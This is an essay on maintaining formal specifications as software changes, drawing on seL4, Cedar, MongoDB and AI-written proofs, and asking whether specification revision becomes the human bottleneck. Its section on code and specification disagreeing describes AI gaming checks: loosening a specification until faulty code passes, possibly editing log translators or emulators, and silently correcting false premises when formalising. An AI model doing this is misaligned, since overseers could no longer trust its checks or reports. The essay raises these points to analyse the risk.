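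The seL4 developers keep the kernel and its proofs in separate repositories, which change independently. According to Klein and Kolanski, an automated pipeline checks the proofs after changes to either one and records which proof versions apply to which kernel version. The record is a file, described in seL4's *Verification manifest updater* (2021), that always points to the newest proofs but to a specific version of the kernel. The verifiers can therefore keep improving the proofs, and anyone can look up which kernel version the team believes it has verified.

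Many proposed changes concern boards or features that have no proofs. These should not affect the verified code, but sometimes they do. Klein's *The seL4 GitHub test suite* describes a quick check for differences that could affect the proofs. If it finds none, the proofs will pass. If it finds some, the proofs may still pass, but a developer has to start the full proof run to find out. In a log from seL4 (2025), one full run took 3 hours and 7 minutes, and another the next day took 17 minutes.

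Amazon has published figures on how often code changes break proofs. From November 2016, an automated system reran the proofs for three parts of s2n, Amazon's TLS library, whenever a developer proposed or made a change. By 2018 it had run 956 times, and the verifiers had updated the proofs by hand three times, each time finishing before reviewers had approved the code. Some of the 956 runs followed changes to code the proofs did not cover, so the rate for verified code must be higher than 3 in 956. For AWS-LC, a separate cryptographic library, AWS (2024) reported about 16 proof fixes for 616 proposed changes in 2023, or 2.6%. A full set of checks took 30 minutes.

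These rates are low partly because the tools find most of the proof automatically. For s2n, a tool compares the result of each C function with the result the specification requires, so a developer can usually rewrite the body of a function without changing the proof. Adding a field to a data structure also requires no change to the proof if the function's result does not depend on that field. Proofs mostly need updating when a function's arguments or the data it relies on change.

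The requirements were also unusually stable. One of the three verified parts computes HMAC, a code that shows whether anyone has altered a message. The published standard for HMAC had changed only once since 2002, without changing what the function computes. A bank that keeps changing its overdraft rules would have to edit its specification far more often.

Even in s2n, a routine repair could require editing the specification. The verifiers typically fixed a broken proof by adding a field to the proof script and then updating the specification to use it, but they did not report how many of their three updates did this. A team that freezes its specification during repairs, as the bank did for its AI agent, would need a person to approve such an edit.

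The s2n team accepted a weaker guarantee for HMAC to keep the checks fast and automatic. The tool handles only messages of a fixed length, so the team checked six hash functions with three key sizes and six message sizes each. Checking these 108 combinations took ten minutes on average and covered every branch of the code, but it did not prove the code correct for all message lengths.

The team also ran the proofs on copies of the code with deliberate mistakes, such as an incorrect defence against timing attacks. If a proof passed on one of these copies, something was wrong with the tools. A test like this would have caught the fault in IronFleet's build tool, which accepted any program after the prover crashed.

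### An executable model beside the code

Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Its authorization engine answers each request with "allow" or "deny". In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe writing the engine twice. One version is a short model in Lean, which serves as the specification. For instance, it allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. The other is the production code in Rust, which is faster and gives helpful error messages.

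The engineers proved properties of the Lean model, but not that the Rust code refines it. They thought the tools for verifying Rust were too limited in 2024, and that running code generated from Lean would be hard to debug. Instead they used differential testing, giving both versions the same random rules and requests and comparing the answers. Eight tests each ran for six hours a day on four virtual processors. Some compared the two versions, and others checked the Rust code alone, for example by printing a rule, reading it back in and checking that it was still the same.

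The model had 1,673 lines, about 11% as many as the production code's 15,693. The proofs took another 5,714 lines, and Lean checked them and compiled the models in about three minutes. Writing the proofs exposed 4 bugs. Testing exposed 21, 10 of them by comparing the model with the production code.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. Several were in the code that reads rules, and testing missed them because the random generator produced only well-formed rules. Another was in the validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. The validator ran forever on certain inputs, which random tests were extremely unlikely to produce. The engineers found this bug because Lean requires a proof that a recursive function always finishes.

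A simple calculation shows how rare a bug has to be to escape. If each random input triggers it with probability p, then N independent tests all miss it with probability:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, says Cedar now runs about 100 million differential tests every night. If one input in 100 million triggers a bug, a night's tests have a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of missing it, but would probably find it within a few days. If only one input in a trillion triggers the bug, a full year of tests has a 96% chance of missing it. These figures are rough because Cedar's inputs are not fully independent.

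The choice of inputs matters as much as their number. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions in one generator's rules were simply "true" or "false", which tested almost nothing. A new generator reduced this share to 9.7%.

A model is useful only if somebody updates it when the intended behaviour changes. Amazon planned for this when it built ShardStore, which stores customers' data on disk for the S3 cloud storage service. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues describe the work in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021). They wanted their checks to stay in use after formal methods experts were no longer involved, so they wrote the models in Rust, the language the engineers already used, and kept them with the production code.

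ShardStore had more than 40,000 lines of code. The models were about 1% of that size, and the properties and testing code around them made up a further 12% of the code base. The model of one complicated disk structure is just a table of keys and values. After each operation, a test checks that the model and the real system hold the same data. An extended model specifies which recent changes the system may lose in a crash. Separate models cover operations that overlap in time, but the team had found no good automatic way to test crashes and overlapping operations together. The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching production.

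Engineers also use the models in ordinary unit tests, where a model stands in for the real component. If they change a component's behaviour without updating its model, tests of the code that uses the component may fail or test the wrong thing. This gives them a practical reason to update the specification themselves.

Experts wrote the first models and tests for ShardStore, and by 2021 the engineering team had written 18% of that code. According to slides from a talk on *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, non-experts had written 20% of the model code, and a third of the engineers had written new models or checks. ShardStore had been in production for little more than a year at the time, so these figures show that a handover to the engineers had begun, but not whether it lasted until 2026.

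### Recorded runs

The database company MongoDB specifies some of its algorithms in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the permitted steps between them. Engineers can use a model checker, a program that explores every state the specification can reach. But model checking doesn't show whether the production code follows the specification.

Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) tried to connect specification and code in two experiments, which *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) revisits. One experiment used trace checking. A trace is a log of the states a program passes through during a run. The engineers added logging to the database server, ran about 300 existing tests and a randomised one on groups of three servers, and translated the logs into TLA+. They then used the model checker to test whether the specification allowed each sequence of states.

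The engineers gave up after ten weeks, because no trace had ever matched the specification. It had taken them a month just to record a consistent snapshot of a server that does many things at once. The specification was also too simple. Each group of servers has one leader, and when the leadership changes, the old leader steps down before the new one takes over, but the specification treated this as a single step. The engineers knew about the difference and tried to work around it in the script that translated the logs, but this never worked. Most of their code was specific to this specification, so they would have had to start almost from scratch on the next.

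The other experiment went in the opposite direction, generating tests from a specification. Hirschhorn took two weeks to translate about 1,000 lines of C++ into TLA+. The code contained the rules for merging conflicting edits from several mobile devices. For three devices that each make one change to a list of three items, the model checker found every possible sequence of events, and Hirschhorn's program turned them into 4,913 tests. These covered every branch of the code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests. The translation also exposed a bug that kept the merging algorithm from ever finishing if one device swapped two items while another moved one.

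Trace checking finds behavior that the specification forbids, but it can miss code that never does something the specification describes. Generated tests can find these omissions. For example, a scheduler that always picked the idle thread would pass a trace check against seL4's abstract specification but fail a generated test that requires another thread to run.

MongoDB has since withdrawn the mobile product, but it has kept working on both methods. In 2025 it published work on generating tests from a specification of its storage engine. Davis reports that another group got trace checking to work for the Confidential Consortium Framework, a large C++ system, after spending months bringing the specification and code into line. Newer versions of the model checker can fill in values that a log leaves out, which avoids some of the trouble with snapshots. If Davis started again, he would record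 easily observed events such as network messages, and fix each difference between specification and code as soon as it appeared.

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) applied a form of trace checking to payment code that Claude models had written for the till at the restaurant he runs. For each of 101 steps from 23 test scenarios, he recorded the state before the step, the action, and the state after it. A specification passes if it turns the first state into exactly the second. The tests used an emulator of the payment company's service instead of the real one.

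A specification that accurately described the code passed all 101 steps. To check the method, Dubray removed one rule from the specification, which then failed only the three steps that depended on that rule. But the payment code had seven faults in how it handled failures, and the recordings included some of their effects. In two scenarios, the code accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked it as paid. The specification passed those steps too, because it described what the code did.

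Dubray found most of the faults in another way, by using a model checker to test separate rules about what the system should do. One rule was that the till must never lose track of a successful charge. The model checker found that if staff cancelled a payment while the request was still on its way, the customer could still pay. The payment company would take the money, but the till would show the sale as cancelled.

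The recordings also did not reveal a mistake that the code and the emulator shared. If the till sends a payment request twice, the payment company replies with the identifier of the existing payment. The code and the emulator both put this identifier in the wrong part of the reply, so every recorded run looked correct. A single request to the payment company's test service exposed the error. Recordings from real use would not have contained it.

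This was one small workflow in the researcher's own system, and Claude models wrote the code and did much of the auditing. But the result about the faulty payments doesn't depend on how typical the system is, because any specification that accurately describes faulty code will pass a comparison with that code.

### When code and specification disagree

All three methods can show that the code and the specification differ, but none can show which is right. Before anyone edits either, the maintainer has to decide whether the code, the specification or the requirement is wrong. Cedar's engineers met all three cases:

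| What was wrong | What happened | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The Rust validator rejected some valid rules | The code |
| Specification | The Lean model rejected "::" in internet addresses, where it is allowed | The model, and any proofs that break |
| Requirement | Code and model measured the length of a text in different units | The requirement, then whatever no longer fits it |

In the last case, the engineers agreed that the feature confused users more than it helped them, and dropped it. MongoDB's mobile team also dropped the operation that swapped two items.

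Disselkoen and colleagues attribute two of the ten differences between code and model to the Rust code and one to the model. They describe the other seven only as differences, such as a function with two names or an address format that one version accepted and the other did not. For differences like these, someone has to choose which version to follow.

Suppose a bank has decided that overdrawn customers must pay money in before they can withdraw again. The new specification includes this rule, but a test shows that the code still pays out 30 from an account at −20. A programmer may have missed one path through the code. The maintainer may have misunderstood the bank, which wanted the rule for personal accounts only. Or the bank may not have thought about regular bill payments, and must now decide whether to block them too. The maintainer can ask the owner of the rule what should happen in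 this case, without revealing what the code does. Once the owner has decided, the maintainer corrects whatever disagrees with that decision and keeps the case as a permanent test.

*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that every intended change in behaviour should start with a change to the specification. If a team follows this rule and a mismatch appears after a code edit, it can start by assuming that the code is wrong. This is a useful default, but the specification may have been wrong all along, as with "::".

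Sometimes a team has good reason to make the specification match the code. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon rebuilt an existing authorization engine with a formal specification. Before deploying the new engine, the engineers compared the specification with the old engine's behaviour on 10¹⁵ samples from production. Customers presumably relied on the old engine's decisions, so matching them was a requirement.

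An AI system that resolves every mismatch between code and specification by loosening the specification makes the check worthless. Let C be the set of things the code can do and S the set of things the specification allows. The check passes if C is contained in S. If the AI adds each forbidden behaviour to S when a check finds it, C will eventually be contained in S whatever the code does. For example, if a bug makes a bank's `withdraw` function pay out money without reducing the balance, the AI would change the specification to allow an unchanged balance. Correct code and faulty code would then both pass, so the bank could not use the check to distinguish them.

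Dubray had two strong models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each write five specifications from the faulty payment code. In the simplest of the formats he tested, all ten passed every recorded step. After the code was repaired, the same models wrote ten new specifications from it, which passed all 99 steps of a new set of recordings. A team that had AI rewrite the specification after every code change would have seen a perfect score both times. The old specification, left unchanged, failed exactly the six steps whose behaviour the repair had changed.

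A specification derived from code is useful for detecting changes in behaviour, provided nobody regenerates it automatically. MongoDB hopes that language models will write models of how its systems behave and generate tests from them. Such tests could warn developers about an accidental change, but they would also flag the fix for any bug that was present when the AI wrote the model.

Omitting a single clause can weaken a specification. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates AI-written specifications for Rust programs, gives an example where the AI leaves out the condition that a function's result must belong to a given set. Comparing the AI's specification with a trusted reference specification exposes the omission. A maintainer can use the last approved version as the reference, as long as the AI cannot overwrite it.

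The AI also should not be able to edit the program that translates logs into the specification's terms, or any emulator the tests use. MongoDB's engineers tried to use their translation script to hide a known mismatch, and an AI system trying to make a check pass could do the same. The AI can still do most of the work on a mismatch, such as finding the smallest input that triggers it, collecting the relevant documents and drafting an edit for each possible resolution.

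The choice between those drafts can depend on facts that aren't in any file. An early version of the repair to Dubray's till gave automatic refunds when a card paid only part of the bill. The till cannot limit which employees give refunds, so this would have let all of them do it. Dubray, the owner, ruled it out, and staff must now issue refunds through the payment company's website, which has its own login.

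## Does specification revision become the lasting human bottleneck?

No file recorded who may give refunds at Dubray's restaurant, so the owner had to decide. If AI takes over the code and the proofs, most of the work left for people may be of this kind. Several researchers and companies already call the specification the new bottleneck, but they can mean different things by it:

- People spend a growing share of their time on each change revising the specification.
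- People spend more hours in total revising specifications.
- Only people can revise specifications.

Each claim can be true without the others. The share of a team's time spent on specifications might double even as the hours spent on them fall, and AI could later take over work that now fills most of a maintainer's day.

### A larger share of each change

Suppose a small feature takes one day to decide on and build, and five days to re-verify. These are roughly the proportions of the small system call that the seL4 team added. Suppose AI then cuts the human part of re-verification to half a day:

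| Illustrative figures | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide and build | 1 day | 1 day |
| Re-verify | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Total human time | 6 days | 1.5 days |
| Share spent deciding and building | 17% | 67% |

Deciding and building takes exactly as long as before, but its share of the time has quadrupled. It also limits how much proof repair by AI can speed up a change. With d for the days spent deciding and building, v for the days spent re-verifying, and k for the factor by which AI reduces v, the speed-up is:

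(d + v) / (d + v/k).

For d = 1, v = 5 and k = 10, this is 6/1.5 = 4. Even if re-verification took no human time, the speed-up could not exceed 6/1 = 6. Beyond that, only faster decisions or faster coding would help.

The 67% is too high for the specification alone, because the day also includes writing code. Suppose people spend half of that day deciding what the specification should say and the other half coding, and AI cuts the coding to a tenth of a day. The change then takes 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.1 days, and deciding what the specification should say takes 45% of that time.

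But people may spend the remaining half-day of re-verification reading changed definitions and tracing premises, as Wang did for CertiGC. If we count that as specification work, the specification share is 1.0/1.1 = 91%. Anyone who quotes a share therefore has to state whether it counts reviewing as specification work.

AI can save people the most time when nobody has to decide what to prove. Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct. People spent about 2 person-days on this, and the company estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. Anthropic had a team of AI agents formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in just under two weeks. A program then confirmed that the theorem matched its statement in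 Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

Both projects had a fixed target. A bank that introduces overdrafts has no trusted formal statement to compare its new specification with, so people have to judge it.

### More hours in total

Suppose the same team has 120 working days a year for changes. At 6 days each, it can make 20 changes and spends 20 days deciding and building. At 1.5 days each, it can make 80 changes, and deciding and building takes 80 days, four times as many, though still one day per change.

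The total doesn't have to rise. If the bank wants only 20 changes a year, the team still spends 20 days deciding and building, and finishes everything in 30 days instead of 120. If AI also halves the time needed to decide and build, that work takes 40 days for 80 changes. Total hours rise only if the number of changes grows faster than the time per change falls.

Kleppmann argues that verification isn't worthwhile for most systems because their bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would rule them out. If proofs become much cheaper, verification becomes worthwhile for many more systems, and somebody has to keep each new specification up to date. He also expects people to want proofs for AI-generated code so that they can skip reviewing it.

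Existing systems have a backlog of postponed work too. Ochem put off his proof repair for years because he could not justify spending days on code he already knew to be correct. But that repair did not involve the specification, so clearing a backlog of similar repairs would not add specification hours. Features such as mixed-criticality scheduling would add some, because each one changes what the kernel has to do. These are plausible reasons to expect more specification hours, but nobody has yet measured an increase from them.

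### The case for a lasting bottleneck

Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from the proof to the specification, but he doesn't predict that specifications will hold projects back for long. He thinks writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand, and he suspects the limiting factor will soon be culture, because engineers will have to realise that formal methods have become practical. His argument supports the claim that specification will become a larger share of the work, but not the claim that only people can do it.

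The developers of F* are more concerned that, without good structure, agents can produce far more than people can review. Agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of code and proof for a garbage collector that can replace the one in OCaml 4.14.0, and more than 100,000 for an implementation of TLS 1.3. The developers want people to choose a system's abstractions carefully, so that agents can work effectively and people can still understand the result. This takes human time that the calculations above leave out, but it might make each later revision quicker to review.

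Specialists at a September 2025 seminar also expected specifications to need more human attention. In their report on the seminar, *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues predict that writing, maintaining and evolving specifications will become an essential skill for software engineers. They add that researchers have paid relatively little attention to maintaining specifications as requirements change.

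Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented early results from an experiment in which people and AI agents designed search-and-rescue drones from the same objectives and constraints. The agents wrote well-formed specifications, but they lost track of context and settled on concrete details too early, and one error in meaning could lead to others. The human designers used background knowledge that was missing from the requirements and reworded the problem several times before formalizing it.

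Castillo-Effen concluded that autonomous agents cannot reliably produce formal specifications without human oversight and better ways of handling context and uncertainty. The summary of his talk gives no scores, and the seminar predates the models that, according to the F* developers, made proof automation practical. His results are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, and even weaker evidence that the limit is permanent.

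More recently, Spiwack found that specifications were also difficult for an expert. He wrote them himself for his small logic solver and left the code and proofs to an agent. The specification took up much of his attention. Its main invariant was about 50 lines long, and he forgot parts of it. The agent could spend a long time on a proof before the mistake became apparent, and then he had to revise the invariant. But when the agent concluded that something was unprovable, it gave him counterexamples and explained them well, which helped him with the revisions.

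Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that offers formal verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this. Most of their figures come from other researchers, however:

- When the SysMoBench team asked Claude to specify the code of etcd, a data store that uses Raft, it returned what was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. Across leading models, specifications scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.
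- In a study of graduate-level mathematics, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.
- In a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

These studies tested specifications written from scratch. A maintainer usually has an approved specification and can ask the agent to change only part of it, which should be easier. An agent can also keep correcting its draft until it matches the code, because a program can measure how well the two agree, but no program can measure how well the draft matches what people want unless somebody has already written that down precisely.

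Another of their examples suggests that better models may not solve this problem. Researchers gave AI systems the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct result is 45) and asked for a formal version. One system made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and the false conclusion becomes provable. All the specially trained systems in the study sometimes made silent corrections like this, and the systems that were best at formalising true statements did this most often. A maintainer therefore can't assume that an agent with a good record on correct requirements will expose a mistaken one.

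### Turning existing tests into specifications

The best evidence against a lasting bottleneck comes from a project in which people did not have to write a new specification for each library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports this joint work with Theorem on security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software by running it on large numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes.

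Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes an input and passes it to the library. For the bank, an entry point might split the input into an account number and an amount, and then call `withdraw`. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the project turned these tests into theorems. Claude's task was to prove, for a compiled program P:

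For every input x smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally when given x.

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that stop the program if a condition is false). Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. Because the theorems are about the compiled program, they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

The project also included some maintenance. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), a news report by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, Claude found hundreds of hidden bugs, fixed bugs itself and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary tests were unlikely to trigger it. Nobody has to revise the specification for a fix like this, because the required property, that the program exits normally, stays the same.

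Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification had been too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic said this project took a few weeks, but that is elapsed time, so we can't tell from it how many hours people worked. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the 239 entry points, an average of roughly 750,000 each. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need almost six years to read all 180 million. Anthropic expects better models and reused proofs to reduce the cost considerably, which suggests that the computing is still expensive.

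The guarantees depend on several assumptions about the environment. The model covers programs that run on RISC-V processors with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded at run time. It also includes a description of how Linux behaves. The guarantees don't apply if the same library is compiled for an Intel processor or called from several threads.

The theorems also cover only the chosen entry points, so a library can contain bugs elsewhere. Claude failed to prove some targets. Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, is publishing selected materials and has invited others to check them. These include the specifications of the unproved targets and the proofs for programs that needed no fixes.

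### Do "does not crash" properties need revising?

A requirement not to crash changes much less often than a requirement about what a program should do. Allowing overdrafts changed the bank's condition for paying out, but the statement "`withdraw` exits normally" needed no edit. If the bank wanted only protection from crashes and memory errors, it could add many features with almost no specification work.

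The no-crash property is stable because it captures so few requirements. A version of `withdraw` that refuses every request would satisfy it by exiting normally, as would one that pays out money without reducing the balance. The resent withdrawal request would not violate it either. The property avoids the omissions that *SWE-PROOF* found in AI-written specifications, but only because it leaves out nearly all of the required behaviour.

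Some changes would still require people to revise these specifications. If a fuzz test asserts that the balance is never negative, the bank has to change that assertion when it starts allowing overdrafts. If a library starts to use several threads, the environment assumptions become false. If a developer adds a function that no existing entry point calls, the old theorems still hold but do not cover it.

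This last case shows that reusing tests moves some of the human work to the tests. Somebody chose which functions each entry point calls, in what order and with what set-up. A proof based on a test that always chose the signature algorithm first would have missed the fault in openHiTLS, so a maintainer still has to check whether the tests reflect how people use the library.

But the move also makes the work easier. Developers had already written these tests for another purpose, in ordinary programming languages that many people can read and edit. The property "exits normally" is the same for every library, so experts can review it once and reuse it. AI could also draft an entry point for each new function, and people would check that it represents real use.

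The project is therefore strong evidence that specialists don't need to write a specification for each library to get a basic guarantee. It is much weaker evidence about software whose specifications describe features, such as the bank or seL4, because Claude did not have to work out what a feature should do.

### Other possible bottlenecks

Reviewing a specification may take more time than revising it. A recent example is FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the protocol exists as a paper, a formal version in Lean and running code. The developers do not promise that all three agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand, with help from an interactive visualiser that the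 developers supply.

They also wrote a fast verifier in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean as a reference, and the two agreed on every test proof. Comparing them can reveal where the programs differ, but not whether the Lean statements match what people want. Reading those statements is part of checking the specification, so as a possible human bottleneck it is only partly separate from specification revision.

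In the search for security flaws, AI has produced results faster than people can check them, creating a long review queue. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic provides AI models to security researchers. By 8 October 2026, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed about 6,000. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

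It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through the project. Of the 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

The proof assistant rejects invalid proofs automatically, so they should not create the same queue. But if agents proposed 29,000 revisions to specifications, people could face a similar backlog.

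Computing can delay a change that takes people little time. Spiwack often used up his weekly allowance of AI processing in less than two days, and a cheaper model gave disastrous results. He guessed that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the program. Checking proofs also takes time. If an agent had to run seL4's full proofs 30 times in a row, at about three hours each, the change would wait nearly four days. People could work on something else meanwhile, so the computer would be the bottleneck for that change but not for the team. Faster hardware, or checking only the affected files, could reduce the delay.

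Incompatible tools may also be a lasting bottleneck. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that AI makes proofs abundant, but that they often cannot be combined. There are dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C, memory and concurrency. Suppose the bank verifies `withdraw` in Rocq and its network protocol in Lean. When the bank adds request identifiers, the maintainer has to state the rule in both systems, and somebody has to confirm that the two statements mean the same thing.

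Galois, a formal methods company, wants one shared formal description of each major programming language, and translations that carry proofs between tools. It would benefit from investment in this work. Theorem's translation of a whole textbook suggests that AI could remove some of the barriers between proof assistants. But a textbook is much more orderly than production software, and translating a proof does not reconcile two different models of how memory works. Incompatible tools could therefore waste human time for years, though Galois regards the problem as solvable.

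Deciding what the system should do seems likely to remain a human bottleneck longest. Metz, in an article for the New York Times, points out that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. The bank learns that it needs a rule for overdrawn customers when somebody asks what happens at a balance of −20. It has to choose that rule whether or not it uses formal proofs. Managers might discuss it for two weeks before a proof engineer changes the formula in an hour, in which case better specification tools would hardly speed up the change. A precise question, such as whether a customer at −20 may withdraw 30, could shorten the discussion considerably.

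### Drafting a revision and accepting it

Revising a specification involves two tasks. One is drafting the revision, which AI already does. Codex drafted CertiGC's new invariant, and Accord drafts specifications for C functions. AI and people both make mistakes when drafting, but neither the CertiGC project nor Spiwack's experiment suggests that a person has to write the first draft.

The other task is accepting the revision. When the bank accepts an overdraft limit of 50, it commits to paying out money on those terms and answering for the losses. An AI system might predict the bank's decision correctly every time, but the bank hasn't agreed to the revision until somebody with the authority to decide accepts it, and greater ability doesn't give an AI system that authority.

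However, people can delegate authority. A bank may already let junior staff approve small loans, and it could let an AI system accept certain revisions in the same way. It could sensibly start with revisions that pass the compatibility test, which a proof assistant can check. That test does not cover secrecy, so the bank might also require the system to preserve every confidentiality property. It might also require the system to refer any new environment assumption to a person.

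Delegation would also affect the total hours. Suppose the team makes 80 changes a year and the rules allow AI to accept 60 of them. People then decide on the other 20, the same number as before AI sped up re-verification. They also have to write the rules and periodically check that the revisions AI accepted were reasonable.

How much an organisation delegates to AI will depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A restaurant might let AI change the layout of its receipts but still want the owner to decide who can give refunds. A regulator might require a named person to approve every change to the specification of an aircraft's software. People would then still be needed because of rules about responsibility, even if AI made better decisions.

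### The missing measurements

Some available figures indicate how quickly AI can reduce proof work, but not what happens to specification work over time. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a Rocq proof that, under a design for account reserves, every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. The company would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of this proof automatically. That would leave at most about one day of human work, assuming five-day weeks.

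That estimate is a guess, and it covers only the proof. The design has a subtle exception that lets some accounts spend part of their reserve, and somebody had to describe it correctly in the model. If this took two days, AI would raise its share of human time from 9% (2 of 22 days) to 67% (2 of 3 days). If it took two weeks, it was already a third of the work before AI helped.

Other figures have similar limits. Theorem's two person-days covered a single translation, and Ochem's hour covered a single repair. Wang counted prompts over 12 days, and Xu and Odersky counted tasks and human interventions. seL4's effort records for the confidentiality work do not separate specification edits from proof updates. None of these sources records the human hours spent on each change, split by activity, over years of maintenance by AI.

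A team could collect this information by recording, for each change:

- the hours people spend deciding the requirement
- the hours they spend drafting or editing formal statements
- the hours they spend reviewing those statements and checking premises
- the hours they spend writing code and guiding proof repairs
- the time the change spends waiting for a person, and the time it spends waiting for a computer
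- whether AI drafted the revision, and whether the owner accepted it unchanged.

The first three items would give the share of human time spent on specifications under a broad definition, and the second alone would give it under a narrow one. Comparing yearly totals would show whether the hours were rising. The last item would show how much drafting AI had taken over. The team would also need to record the kind of change, because a year of proof repairs would otherwise look like a fall in specification work.

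Hours spent on specifications can be a misleading measure if nobody records mistakes, because a team that approves AI-written revisions without reading them would report very few. Teams should therefore also record each specification error they discover later and the date someone accepted the faulty revision. Some of these errors take years to appear, so the first year's figures could look better than they should.
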